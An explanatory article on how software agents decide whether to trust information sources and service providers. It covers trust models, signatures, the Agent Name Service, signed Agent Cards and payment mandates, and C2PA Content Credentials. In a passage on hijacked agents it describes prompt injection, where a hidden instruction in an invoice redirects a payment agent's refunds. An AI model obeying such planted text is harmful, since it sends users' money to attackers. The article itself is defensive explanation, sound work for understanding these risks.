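# How software agents judge whether to trust information and service providers

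## What an agent must decide before it believes a source or hires a provider

A software agent is a program that chooses and acts for an owner who has not specified each step. An AI agent is a software agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Agents look things up, buy data, use tools and pass work to other agents. Much of this happens on open networks, where anyone can offer information or a service, and the agent often has no history with the source or provider. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of research going back to 1980, describes networks in which agents with different owners interact but do not naturally share a system for identity, reputation or payment.

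Computer scientists have tried since at least the 1990s to give programs a usable notion of trust, as Hu and Rong (2025) recount in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. Suppose, for example, that a potter in Portugal sells through her own website, and a shop in Osaka wants forty bowls. Her agent needs today's exchange rate to quote a price in yen, and a translation to send the terms of sale in Japanese. It finds a website that publishes rates and an online service that translates contracts, but it has never dealt with either.

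The agent must decide whether to believe the exchange rate it is given, but for the translation it must decide whether to rely on a provider. That means paying, handing over the document and counting on getting a faithful version back, all before the translator has produced anything to believe. In *Towards Content Trust of Web Resources*, Gil and Artz (2006) call the first kind of judgment content trust, since it concerns a particular piece of information in a particular context. They call a blanket judgment about a party, based on its identity and behaviour, entity trust. They argue that a reader may end up distrusting a highly trusted source's answer if several sources of low standing agree on a different one. A source can also be very accurate but out of date, which matters a good deal with exchange rates.

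The two decisions overlap somewhat. A finished translation is in effect a claim that the Japanese text means what the Portuguese text means, and a site that publishes rates every day is in a sense a provider. But distinguishing them helps an agent avoid the easy mistake of concluding that a statement is true because the party making it is who it claims to be or has good ratings.

### Trust and reputation

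In this literature, trust is one agent's own estimate, for one purpose, of whether a source is right or a provider will perform. In most systems it is a number that the agent's program stores and updates. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, add the condition that the other party must have an opportunity to gain by cheating. Trust also has a scope. Jøsang (2007) explains in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that trusting a cryptographic key to be authentic is different from trusting an encyclopedia entry to be correct.

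Reputation is what a community's records show about a party's past conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for how AI agents should hand work to one another, treats reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as private and dependent on context. A translator with an excellent record on restaurant menus may still fall short of what the potter's agent requires for a contract. The record may even mislead, since an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Jøsang illustrates the difference between trust and reputation with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker knows something the community does not, perhaps from direct dealings, and gives that more weight than the ratings.

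Tomašev and colleagues describe trust first as the delegator's degree of belief in the other party and then as a threshold that the delegator sets. Jøsang's older terms distinguish these two ideas. Reliability trust is the estimate of how likely the other party is to perform, and decision trust is the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. In his example, a person who refuses to climb down a worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill will use it in a real fire, although their estimate of the rope's reliability has not changed.

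An agent can calculate its threshold for hiring from the possible gain and loss. Let *p* be the estimated chance that the translator does the job properly, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it does not. Hiring is profitable on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a good contract translation earns the potter 200 euros and a bad one costs her 1,800, her agent should require *p* above 0.9. For a menu, where she would gain or lose 20 euros, any *p* above 0.5 is enough. Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, object that some losses are intolerable however unlikely they are, which this calculation does not take into account.

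Even good trust estimates may not settle which candidate an agent should choose. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, describe an agent that gives one candidate a trust value of 0.6 with full confidence and another a value of 0.8 with a confidence of only 0.4. They reserve the name "trust model" for systems that can make such choices, and only eleven of the eighteen they classified in this way did so.

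### The evidence an agent can use

Gil and Artz list nineteen factors that lead people to trust what they find on the web. Some, such as good spelling and a tidy layout, are less reliable now that anyone can produce them with a language model. Most of the factors still useful to a program fall into seven groups.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own past dealings | How this party has treated this agent before | Everything, at a first meeting |
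| Witnesses | How the party has treated others, by their account | Whether the witnesses are honest |
| Signatures and certificates | Who approved a message, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the message is true |
| Provenance | Where data came from and what happened to it on the way | Whether the origin was right |
| Proofs | That a claim follows from stated premises | Whether the premises hold |
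| Agreement among sources | That several sources give the same answer | Whether they copied one another |
| Incentives | Whether the party stands to lose by cheating | Whether it is competent |

An agent's own dealings with a provider are usually its best evidence, but they take the longest to gather. Ramchurn and colleagues report that below a certain number of encounters, an agent cannot form a reliable estimate. So it turns to witnesses, third parties that report their experience of a provider, often as a rating (a recorded score). Some witnesses gain by disparaging a competitor, and others don't report their experiences. On the auction site eBay, which at the time summed scores of +1 and −1, a seller's total was too high when buyers did not report bad experiences.

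Hearsay makes it harder for an agent to decide whom to trust. Jøsang recommends that witnesses pass on only first-hand experience, because otherwise reports can end up depending on one another in loops. He also distinguishes between trusting someone to do a job and trusting them to recommend someone else for it. For example, an excellent translator may be a poor judge of other translators.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. If a rate site attaches a record showing that its figure came from a central bank at four o'clock and was then rounded by the site to two decimals, the agent can base its decision on whether it trusts the bank. The agent still needs some reason to think the record is genuine.

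A proof here is a chain of reasoning from stated premises to a claim, which the receiver's program can check step by step. For example, an agent given a price in euros and the exchange rate can check the price in yen for itself. The original design for the Semantic Web, a plan from around 2001 for a web that programs could read, included proof checking in its trust layer, though Gil and Artz point out that the design did not mention trust in the content itself. Other proofs use cryptography to show that a program ran as promised. All these proofs need a task that someone can specify exactly and check, as Hu and Rong observe, so none can show that a translation reads well.

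Comparing sources works much better for checking the rate than for checking the translation. The agent can fetch five rates in a second, and if four match, the fifth is probably wrong. But if those four sites all copy one feed, they count as only one source. Two good translations of the same contract, however, may have hardly a sentence in common.

Incentives, by contrast, apply mostly to the provider. A translator might deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats. Hu and Rong list such deposits among their six bases of trust, but note that somebody has to detect the cheating. They also list constraint, meaning technical limits on what the other party can do, and call it a substitute for trust. For example, the potter's agent could remove the customer's name and address from the contract before sending it, so that it has to trust the translator with less information.

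### What a signature shows

Digital signatures are the most exact of these tools and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. The signer's software first generates a pair of keys, which are in effect very long numbers that belong together. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the software combines the message with the private key and produces a short code, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check that comes out as yes or no:

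*signature* = Sign(*private key*, *message*)

Verify(*public key*, *message*, *signature*) = yes or no

A signature check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the message has not changed by a single character. The scheme depends on the assumption that nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. Such assumptions can weaken. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms or mention signatures. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

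An agent cannot tell from a stranger's public key alone whose name belongs with it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given name. The agent's software stores a list of authorities' public keys and uses them to check the signature in the way just described.

On the web, the name in a certificate is often just a domain, the site's address. Let's Encrypt (2015), a certificate authority then about to start issuing such certificates, explained that they contain no information about a website's reputation, real-world identity or safety, and complained that many people assume they do. Google Trust Services, another authority, also does not proactively assess the content of the sites it certifies. A fraudulent exchange-rate site can therefore hold a valid certificate.

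Suppose an honest rate site misplaces a decimal point and signs the result. The signature check passes, so the potter's agent knows that the site approved this figure and that nobody tampered with it on the way. That would be useful in a dispute, but the figure is still wrong by a factor of ten. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir make the point more generally that an agent can't judge the quality of information by its cryptographic security.

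A signed statement can vouch for an agent's skill as well as its identity. Tomašev and colleagues imagine an agent that asks candidates for a credential in translating legal documents, issued by a reputable consortium. The credential is evidence of skill, but the signature shows only that the consortium made that judgment. Hu and Rong warn that issuers can be negligent or captured by the parties they certify. A credential can also remain in force after the holder's work has declined if the issuer is slow to withdraw it.

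### Why open networks make this hard

Parties can join and leave an open network freely. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it is paid and then rejoins under a new identity with a clean record. The obvious remedy is to make new identities hard to get, or worth little at first. SPORAS, a rating system from around 2000, gives every newcomer a low score, so a cheat has little to gain by starting again. An honest translation service gets the same low score on its first day, and fewer customers choose it. Ramchurn and colleagues regard this as a trade-off, and a system with no information about its newcomers probably can't avoid it.

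Ratings are also less reliable when identities are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence meant for many separate parties. Suppose ten real customers have given a translator an average of 2 out of 5. If its owner opens forty accounts and gives a 5 from each, the average rises to 4.4. Requiring signed ratings does not help, because a computer can generate forty pairs of keys in moments. There are theorems about how far a rating formula can resist such attacks, but an agent that sees only the 4.4 cannot tell whether the rating has been inflated.

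Collusion occurs when separate parties, or parties that only look separate, agree to rate each other up or others down. It doesn't require false identities. For example, five real translation firms might give one another top marks and each give a sixth firm 1 out of 5. If the sixth firm had ten honest ratings of 4, its average would drop to 3. An identity check would find nothing wrong, since all five are who they claim to be. A single client can do similar damage to a rival by giving it genuine work and then falsely reporting that it failed, which Tomašev and colleagues call reputation sabotage.

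All these problems stem from a shortage of ground truth, the facts against which someone could check a claim or a rating. Hu and Rong cite a 2001 warning from Friedman and Resnick that even an ideal reputation system works only if honest feedback is plentiful and identities are hard to fake. But honest feedback can still be wrong. The potter does not read Japanese, so if the translator turns a fourteen-day return period into forty days, she may not find out until the bowls come back in the sixth week, if at all. By then her agent may have left a sincere top rating that the next customer will read. Tomašev and colleagues expect errors to surface long after an agent has marked a job complete, and they propose lowering the provider's score retroactively when that happens. That does not help with errors that never surface. A wrong exchange rate is easier to catch, because the next bank statement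 will show what the yen were worth.

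## How the Agent Name Service proves which agent is speaking

Website certificates tie a key to a domain name. The Agent Name Service (ANS) extends this to AI agents, so a caller can check which agent it has reached, the agent's domain and its registered version. The paper that first proposed it, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), argued that the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into network addresses, does too little to verify identity.

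In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced plans to take on the ANS project. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, had the system running months earlier, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. The Linux Foundation launched the project on 10 November with support from eleven organisations and described the ANS specification as "now formalized".

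That description is generous, since the project's own home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the specifications drafts under active development. All seven documents are numbered 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and published without a human reading it first. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), describes the mechanism more fully. It is a draft submitted in April to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and its lead author works at GoDaddy. The draft expired on 15 October, and the November documents differ from it in places.

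### Registering an agent

Suppose the potter's translator asks for payment through an agent at payments.example.com. Under the April draft, the company that runs this agent would have registered it in five steps:

1. The company sends a registration authority the domain name, a version number, at least one address where callers can reach the agent, and a public key.
2. The authority tests whether the company controls the domain. It issues a random value, which the company must place in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and then looks for it there. Websites already get certificates through this procedure, called ACME.
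3. The authority obtains two certificates. The server certificate ties a key to payments.example.com and stays in force when the software changes. The identity certificate ties a key to ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, a name that includes the version.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a public log. Nobody can undo this step.
5. The company adds DNS records that direct callers to the log entry and to a description of the agent.

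Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. Le Fil IA reports that in the November documents, the identity certificate is optional and the only required proof of identity is control of a domain name.

Courtney and colleagues claim that ANS proves which version of an agent its operator declared, and when. If the operator swaps in a different model and doesn't register the change, the certificates stay valid. The draft lists checking what code is actually running only as future work. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, makes the larger claim that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, and a note above the article discloses that GoDaddy contributed to the standard.

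### The public log

The log makes it hard for anyone to add, change or remove a registration unnoticed. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and nobody has a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash under a sound method. The log combines the hashes of its records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. For four records with hashes *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*:

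*root* = H(H(*A*, *B*), H(*C*, *D*))

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies *D* and H(*A*, *B*). The caller computes *C* from the record, works out the root and compares it with the signed one. A proof for a log of *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion registrations, that is about thirty hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar calculation shows whether the log still contains every record it had when an earlier root was signed, so anyone who kept that root can detect a deletion.

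The log will preserve a false record if the registration authority is fooled or corrupt. Courtney and colleagues concede that their guarantees fail if the authority and the log operator collude, and one company may well run both. Their main remedy is to publish each root on an outside ledger that neither party controls. This prevents the two from altering past records, but not from adding new fraudulent ones.

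### What the caller checks

When the potter's agent connects, it makes the three checks Le Fil IA describes on one certificate: that the log contains the certificate for this agent, that the registration is current and not revoked, and that the other party holds the matching private key. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the other party must also sign fresh data during the connection, which requires the private key.

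The caller can do all this online, or offline with a signed receipt from the log and a short-lived status token. When the caller checks offline, news that an operator has revoked a registration can take up to two hours and ten minutes to arrive.

The April draft names three levels of checking. Bronze is an ordinary certificate check. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, and gold adds a check of the log. These levels describe what a particular caller checked, so an agent can't advertise itself as gold. Silver works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of signatures on DNS records. ANS does not require DNSSEC, but *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) notes that DNS-AID, a separate scheme for finding agents, does.

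Under the draft, a caller that cannot reach the log falls back to the weaker silver check and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block traffic to the log could presumably force this downgrade, so for a large payment the caller would do better to wait until the log is reachable.

### Agent Cards and payment mandates

Once the potter's agent knows who is at the other end, it still has to find out what services it can ask for. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google developed for agents that pass work to one another, that information is in a file called an Agent Card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, version, addresses and skills, among other things, but signatures are optional.

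To sign a card, the operator's software puts the fields in a standard order with standard spacing, then signs the result. The standard format ensures that two programs that lay out the file differently still compute the same hash. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the caller repeats the formatting and checks the signature with a key that the signature identifies. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, someone who altered an unprotected card could send calls to a different server, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the agent lacks.

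If the caller is careless, an attacker can get around this by removing the signature, since the protocol allows unsigned cards, or by signing the altered card with a new key and pointing the caller to that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore stresses that a caller needs its own policy on which signers to accept. ANS can help because an operator can have the log store a hash of the agent's description at registration.

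A payment mandate is a signed record that a person authorised an agent to make a purchase. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, argues for such records in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants merchants and banks to be able to verify that a particular person authorised a particular agent, and within what financial limits. He cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early contributions. For example, if the potter signed a mandate letting her agent pay this translator up to 80 euros by Friday, a request for 800 euros would fall outside it.

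ANS itself does not handle that permission. In the April draft an agent proves its own identity, and the human's authorisation travels separately.

| Signed item | Signer | What the signature covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server certificate | Public certificate authority | This key belongs to payments.example.com | Whether the domain's owner is honest |
| Identity certificate | Private certificate authority | This key belongs to version 1.0.0 at that domain | Whether version 1.0.0 is what is running |
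| Log root | Log operator | The exact set of records in the log | Whether the records are true |
| Agent Card | Usually the agent's operator | The addresses, login methods and skills on the card | Whether the agent has those skills |
| Payment mandate | The buyer | The purchase or limits the buyer approved | Whether the seller delivers |

Signed images work on the same principle, with the picture and its history in place of the card.

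### What gets through at payments.example.com

If an impostor tampers with the network so that the potter's agent reaches the wrong server, that server can show a copy of the real certificate but cannot complete the connection without the private key. If someone changes the address on the Agent Card, the signature check fails, provided the caller requires a signature from the right key. The April draft also provides for monitors that compare an agent's live records with the log, and sets a 24-hour target for detecting DNS changes. Monitors can only report mismatches, and the registration authority must verify a mismatch itself rather than act on a single monitor's report.

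A thief who takes over the domain is harder to deal with. Under the draft, the authority is supposed to revoke a domain's active registration when a different operator registers the same domain. This makes sense when a company sells its domain, but a thief who controls the DNS records can pass the same test as a buyer, so the authority could end up revoking the honest agent's registration. The log would still show when this happened.

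Courtney and colleagues open with an example in which a payment agent must wire $50,000 to a supplier, while an attacker waits at a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. ANS only partly solves this problem, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and can register an agent there with a genuine log entry and key. The checks expose the attacker only if the payer already knows the supplier's real domain, perhaps from an earlier contract. To address this, the draft includes an optional identifier for the legal entity behind the agent, which stays the same across domains. According to Le Fil IA, the project has postponed that part.

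A fraudster can register a new payment company under its own name with little more than a domain, and it will pass every check without imitating anyone. The authority is supposed to establish who an agent is, and the draft leaves judging the agent's conduct to outside auditors and reputation scores.

A signed Agent Card can also contain false claims about the agent's skills. Google Cloud defines the skills on a card as things the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but a signature shows only that someone approved the list. Outside evidence can help, such as the auditor's security report included in the April draft's sample card. That card also includes a list of software components that the operator issued itself. A caller should give the two different weight, although the card's signature covers both.

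A legitimate agent that an attacker has hijacked is perhaps the hardest case. Attackers can hijack AI agents through prompt injection, which means placing text in data so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to send all refunds to a new account. If the payment agent follows it, the agent still has its own key, domain and registered version, and its signature on the fraudulent refund is authentic. A mandate limits what the agent can charge the potter, but it won't recover her refund once the agent has sent it to the wrong account.

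*Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance*, an IETF draft from July 2026, describes cases in which valid credentials pass every check but together authenticate the wrong task or party. For example, a real mandate for one purchase might appear in a session about another. The draft proposes that the caller accept a peer only when identity, connection and policy all describe the same interaction. This would catch the misplaced mandate, but it would not stop someone from persuading an agent to misuse the correct mandate.

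### If a signature algorithm fails

Courtney and colleagues make ES256, which combines an elliptic-curve signature method with the hash function SHA-256, the default for signing ANS records. An attacker who could break the method an agent's key relies on could compute that key, complete the connection as payments.example.com and sign any card they liked. Checking the certificate and log entry would not reveal the attack, because both would be genuine.

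Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm in their joint statement of 5 December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether ES256 or any other signature method is affected, and the statement is no reason to treat ANS signatures as broken. But the two companies moved their own switch to the newer US standards up to the first half of 2027.

The April draft requires ANS software to be able to change algorithms. To complete a change, operators would also have to replace keys and certificates, and callers would have to refuse the old algorithm so that an attacker couldn't keep using it.

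### Standards work and the privacy objection

Several standards bodies took up agent identity in 2026, mostly at an early stage. Early in the year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on securing agent systems. In August, Fisher (2026) and Ryan Galluzzo argued in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post, that agents need a strong identity foundation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, launched a focus group in July on keeping agents identifiable and accountable. Constantin (2026) notes in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that such groups gather experts before any formal standard exists. Elsewhere, the designers of ERC-8004 put agents' identities on a blockchain.

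Three sessions at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco dealt with permissions, software identity and the tracing of delegated work. They led Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, to ask how much of this identification is necessary. A service can establish that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. She worries that services will connect an agent's activities across contexts and trace them to its user. Her example is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Together, those instructions reveal far more than a visit to an airline's website.

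Agent Cards raise a related problem. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an IETF draft from February, argues that the cards disclose all of an agent's capabilities at once, and that showing the same card everywhere makes the agent easy to track. It proposes a signed card that reveals different capabilities in different contexts.

ANS can create the same kind of trail. When two registered agents connect under the April draft, the caller presents its identity certificate, which contains its domain name. If the potter registered her agent under her shop's domain, every supplier it asked for a quote would learn whose agent it was, and suppliers could compare what it had asked them. She can avoid this by leaving her agent unregistered where suppliers allow it, since Courtney and colleagues let any caller check payments.example.com without being registered itself.

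## How Content Credentials record where an image came from

Content Credentials are signed records of where a photo, video or other file came from and what happened to it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard, which draws on a project at Adobe and another by the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023 Leica became the first company to build it into a consumer camera, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that uses ANS to check whom it is talking to can use Content Credentials to check a file, regardless of who passed it on.

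Suppose a storm has hit the coast near Porto, and the potter's agent must decide whether to ship the forty bowls through the container terminal there. The agent finds a photo on a newspaper's website that shows the terminal under water.

### What the record contains

Under version 2.3 of the specification, from C2PA (2026), a record has three parts. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model, the GPS position or the use of an AI tool. One of them contains a hash of the image. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim:

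*h* = H(*image data*)

*claim* = H(*camera details*), H(*preview*), H(*assertion containing h*)

*signature* = Sign(*camera's private key*, *claim*)

If someone alters a single pixel, the hash of the image no longer equals *h*. They could write the new hash into the assertion, but then the assertion would not match the claim. If they corrected the claim too, it would not match the signature, and only the holder of the private key can produce a new one.

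The hash cannot cover the whole file, because the record usually sits inside the file and cannot contain its own hash. The standard therefore lets signers exclude parts. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), the excluded parts can include the ordinary metadata fields, where many programs store captions and dates. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this as weak protection and argues that a checker should detect a change to any bit. For now, the potter's agent should take the date from a signed assertion and ignore the ordinary fields.

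Signers have certificates much like those of websites, and a checker accepts a certificate if it leads back to an authority on the checker's list. The coalition introduced an official list with version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). The authorities on that list certify devices and software. A signer needs an extension to the standard to include the verified identity of a person or newspaper.

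### From the camera to the potter's agent

When the photographer presses the shutter, her camera writes the assertions, hashes the image, signs the claim and embeds the record in the JPEG file. If the potter's agent had this file, it could conclude that a device with a certified key produced exactly this image, but not that the terminal was flooded, since an ordinary signing camera would also sign a photo of a computer screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to detect such photos by verifying that the subject was three-dimensional. A time stamp from an independent authority proves that the signature existed by the stated time, but a camera with no connection can only supply the time on its own clock, which may be wrong.

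The newspaper's picture desk then crops the photo and darkens its corners, as in a worked example in C2PA's implementation guidance. The edited image has a new hash, so the editing software writes a second record, which lists both edits, identifies the original photo as the parent and includes the camera's record. The software signs the new record with its own key.

The agent has only the cropped version, so it can't check the original image's hash in the camera's record. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing software therefore checks the original when adding it and stores the result in the new record. The agent may conclude that certified software reported that the original passed this check and was edited twice. If the camera's record still includes a small preview, the agent can also see whether the desk cropped out the dry half of the terminal.

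The list of edits may have gaps. If an intern first crops the photo in a program that does not support the standard, the list will not include that crop. According to the explainer, the next signer implicitly vouches for it. Version 2.3 recommends that each list of edits indicate whether it is complete.

The newspaper's website probably makes smaller copies for phones. Each copy has a different hash, so the publishing system has to sign a third record. Otherwise, readers get a picture whose record is missing or fails the check. If the system signs one, the agent may conclude that it downloaded the picture as the system released it.

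The agent's checking software can reach three verdicts on a record, each of which includes the one before:

| Verdict | What the software found | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record follows the rules of the format | Very little, since anyone can write one |
| Valid | The signature matches, the certificate was in force, and the software found no revocation | One key holder made these statements, perhaps under an invented name |
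| Trusted | The certificate leads back to an authority on the software's list | An accepted authority certified this signer |

The software separately compares the image with the hash in the newest record. The third verdict depends on settings, because an owner can add other authorities to the list or keep a private address book of signers she accepts.

### When the record is missing

If the agent finds the flood photo on social media instead, its Content Credentials may be missing. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The explainer's answer to whether people should distrust a file without them is "Maybe", because adding them is optional.

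A missing record gives the agent stronger evidence that a photo is fake when more genuine photos keep their records. If a share *s* of the genuine photos on a site still have their records, and no fakes have one, a missing record multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by 1/(1 − *s*). The odds rise by only about 5 percent when *s* is 5 percent, but fivefold when *s* is 80 percent.

The agent can sometimes recover a lost record. Some signers add an invisible watermark to the image or store a fingerprint of it, a code that stays roughly the same when someone resizes the picture. Software can use either to look up the record in an online store. This is less exact than matching a hash, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research in which crafted images were matched to the records of legitimate ones. A recovered record is therefore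 better used as a lead than as proof, and here the agent might follow it to the newspaper's own site to find the signed copy. This works only with publishers that sign what they release. The UK government was trialling signing on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

The news site Indicator has twice tested what platforms do with such signals. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third.

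In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 percent, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also varied by generator. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta images that Instagram recognised. Meta marks its images with an IPTC metadata field.

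These figures count visible labels on AI-made content. The share of surviving records could be higher or lower, because a platform can show a label based on a record and then delete the record, or keep the record and show no label. An agent that downloads a picture should therefore check the file for a record, whether or not the platform shows a label.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photos. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators "who require a high level of trustworthiness in their work". A week later, photographer Adam Horshack reported in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) that he could bypass the protection.

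Horshack used the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure feature, which blends several shots into one picture and can take the first from a raw file already on the memory card. He made that file, which showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!", with a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. He then moved the card to the certified camera and took the second shot with the lens cap on, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes. The blending mode he chose keeps the brighter value at each point, so the black frame changed nothing. The camera signed the result, and the online checker of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative passed it. *Content Inauthentication*, an article on a site for Nikon users, explains that the camera never checked whether the raw file was authentic.

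Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September, and the next day Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published the company's suspension notice. The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud. Horshack encoded an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner in Nikon's raw format and got his camera to sign an exact digital copy of it.

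In the third week of September, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. Credentials on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance", according to the email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). This included pictures taken by honest photographers. C2PA's security guidance allows for revoking only the signatures from a particular period, but the signing feature had apparently had this flaw since its release, so there was no safe period to exempt.

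The forged pictures still passed many online checks because, by default, checking software didn't look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the lookup, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the lookup its default.

Version 2.3 of the specification, released after the incident, still lets a checker skip the online lookup, and the checker reports the skip as information, not as a failure. The specification also advises signers to store the authority's answer in the record when they sign, but an answer from 1 September could not reflect a revocation later that month. An agent that relies on a photo should therefore do the lookup itself and treat the certificate's status as unknown if it gets no reply.

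Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and hoped new software would restore the feature. A year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled.

### A valid signature on a false account

The signature on the pug picture was genuine and nobody had altered the file, but the account of where it came from was false. An attacker can do this without a faulty camera. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that a record can attribute an AI-generated picture to a human and still pass the cryptographic checks. An attacker can also remove a record and attach a newly signed one with different statements. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that even accurate records can mislead people, depending on how an app displays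 them. For example, an app might put an "AI" badge on the flood photo because the picture desk used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust.

C2PA says provenance was never meant to certify truth, and its explainer states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". This is a fair answer to the complaint that a signed photo shows a staged scene. Knowing which device took the photo and when can still help a reader investigate.

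The reply fits the Nikon case less well. People needed the camera to sign only what came through its lens, which is a question of provenance, not of whether the scene in the image was real. C2PA could answer that it promises less than this. In its terms, a check shows that the statements are well-formed, unaltered and attached to this file by a known signer, but not that they are true. That position is consistent, but it means that users have to trust the signer to make true statements.

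*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that C2PA's advocates sometimes overstate what it delivers, which may lead policymakers and the public to trust it too much. C2PA's vocabulary probably adds to the confusion. The specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, while the explainer describes a badge signalling that a picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Most people who see the badge will read "authentic" in its everyday sense.

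*Content Inauthentication* argues that such a system has to be completely secure against edge cases. Camera software is unlikely to meet that standard, but an agent can still use signatures that occasionally fail. It should consider who took the photo and what they stood to gain. A press photographer has little reason to fake a flooded terminal, so a trusted record on the newspaper's site is probably enough for the potter's agent to choose another port. If the shop in Osaka later demands a refund and sends a signed photo of forty smashed bowls, the agent has good reason to ask for the pieces back, because the shop took the photo and would gain from the refund.

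## Claims sent with their proofs in the Semantic Web

Content Credentials give a file a signed history, but the receiver has to trust the signer about each entry. *The Semantic Web*, a 2001 Scientific American article by Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, described a plan that would also have let the receiver's program check the reasoning behind a claim. In the article's example, you are looking for a Ms. Cook whom you met at a conference last year. You don't remember her first name, but you know that she worked for one of your clients and that her son went to your old university. An online service places her in Johannesburg, which surprises you, so your computer requests a proof. The service translates its reasoning into a shared logical language and sends it, and a program on your computer checks that this is the right Ms. Cook.

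### A web of statements

The service could reason this way only if the facts were on the web in a form that programs could process. Berners-Lee and colleagues relied on a format called RDF, which breaks information into triples, each rather like the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence. The facts about Ms. Cook might look like this:

(Ms. Cook) (works for) (your client)

(Ms. Cook) (is the mother of) (Daniel Cook)

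(Daniel Cook) (studied at) (your university)

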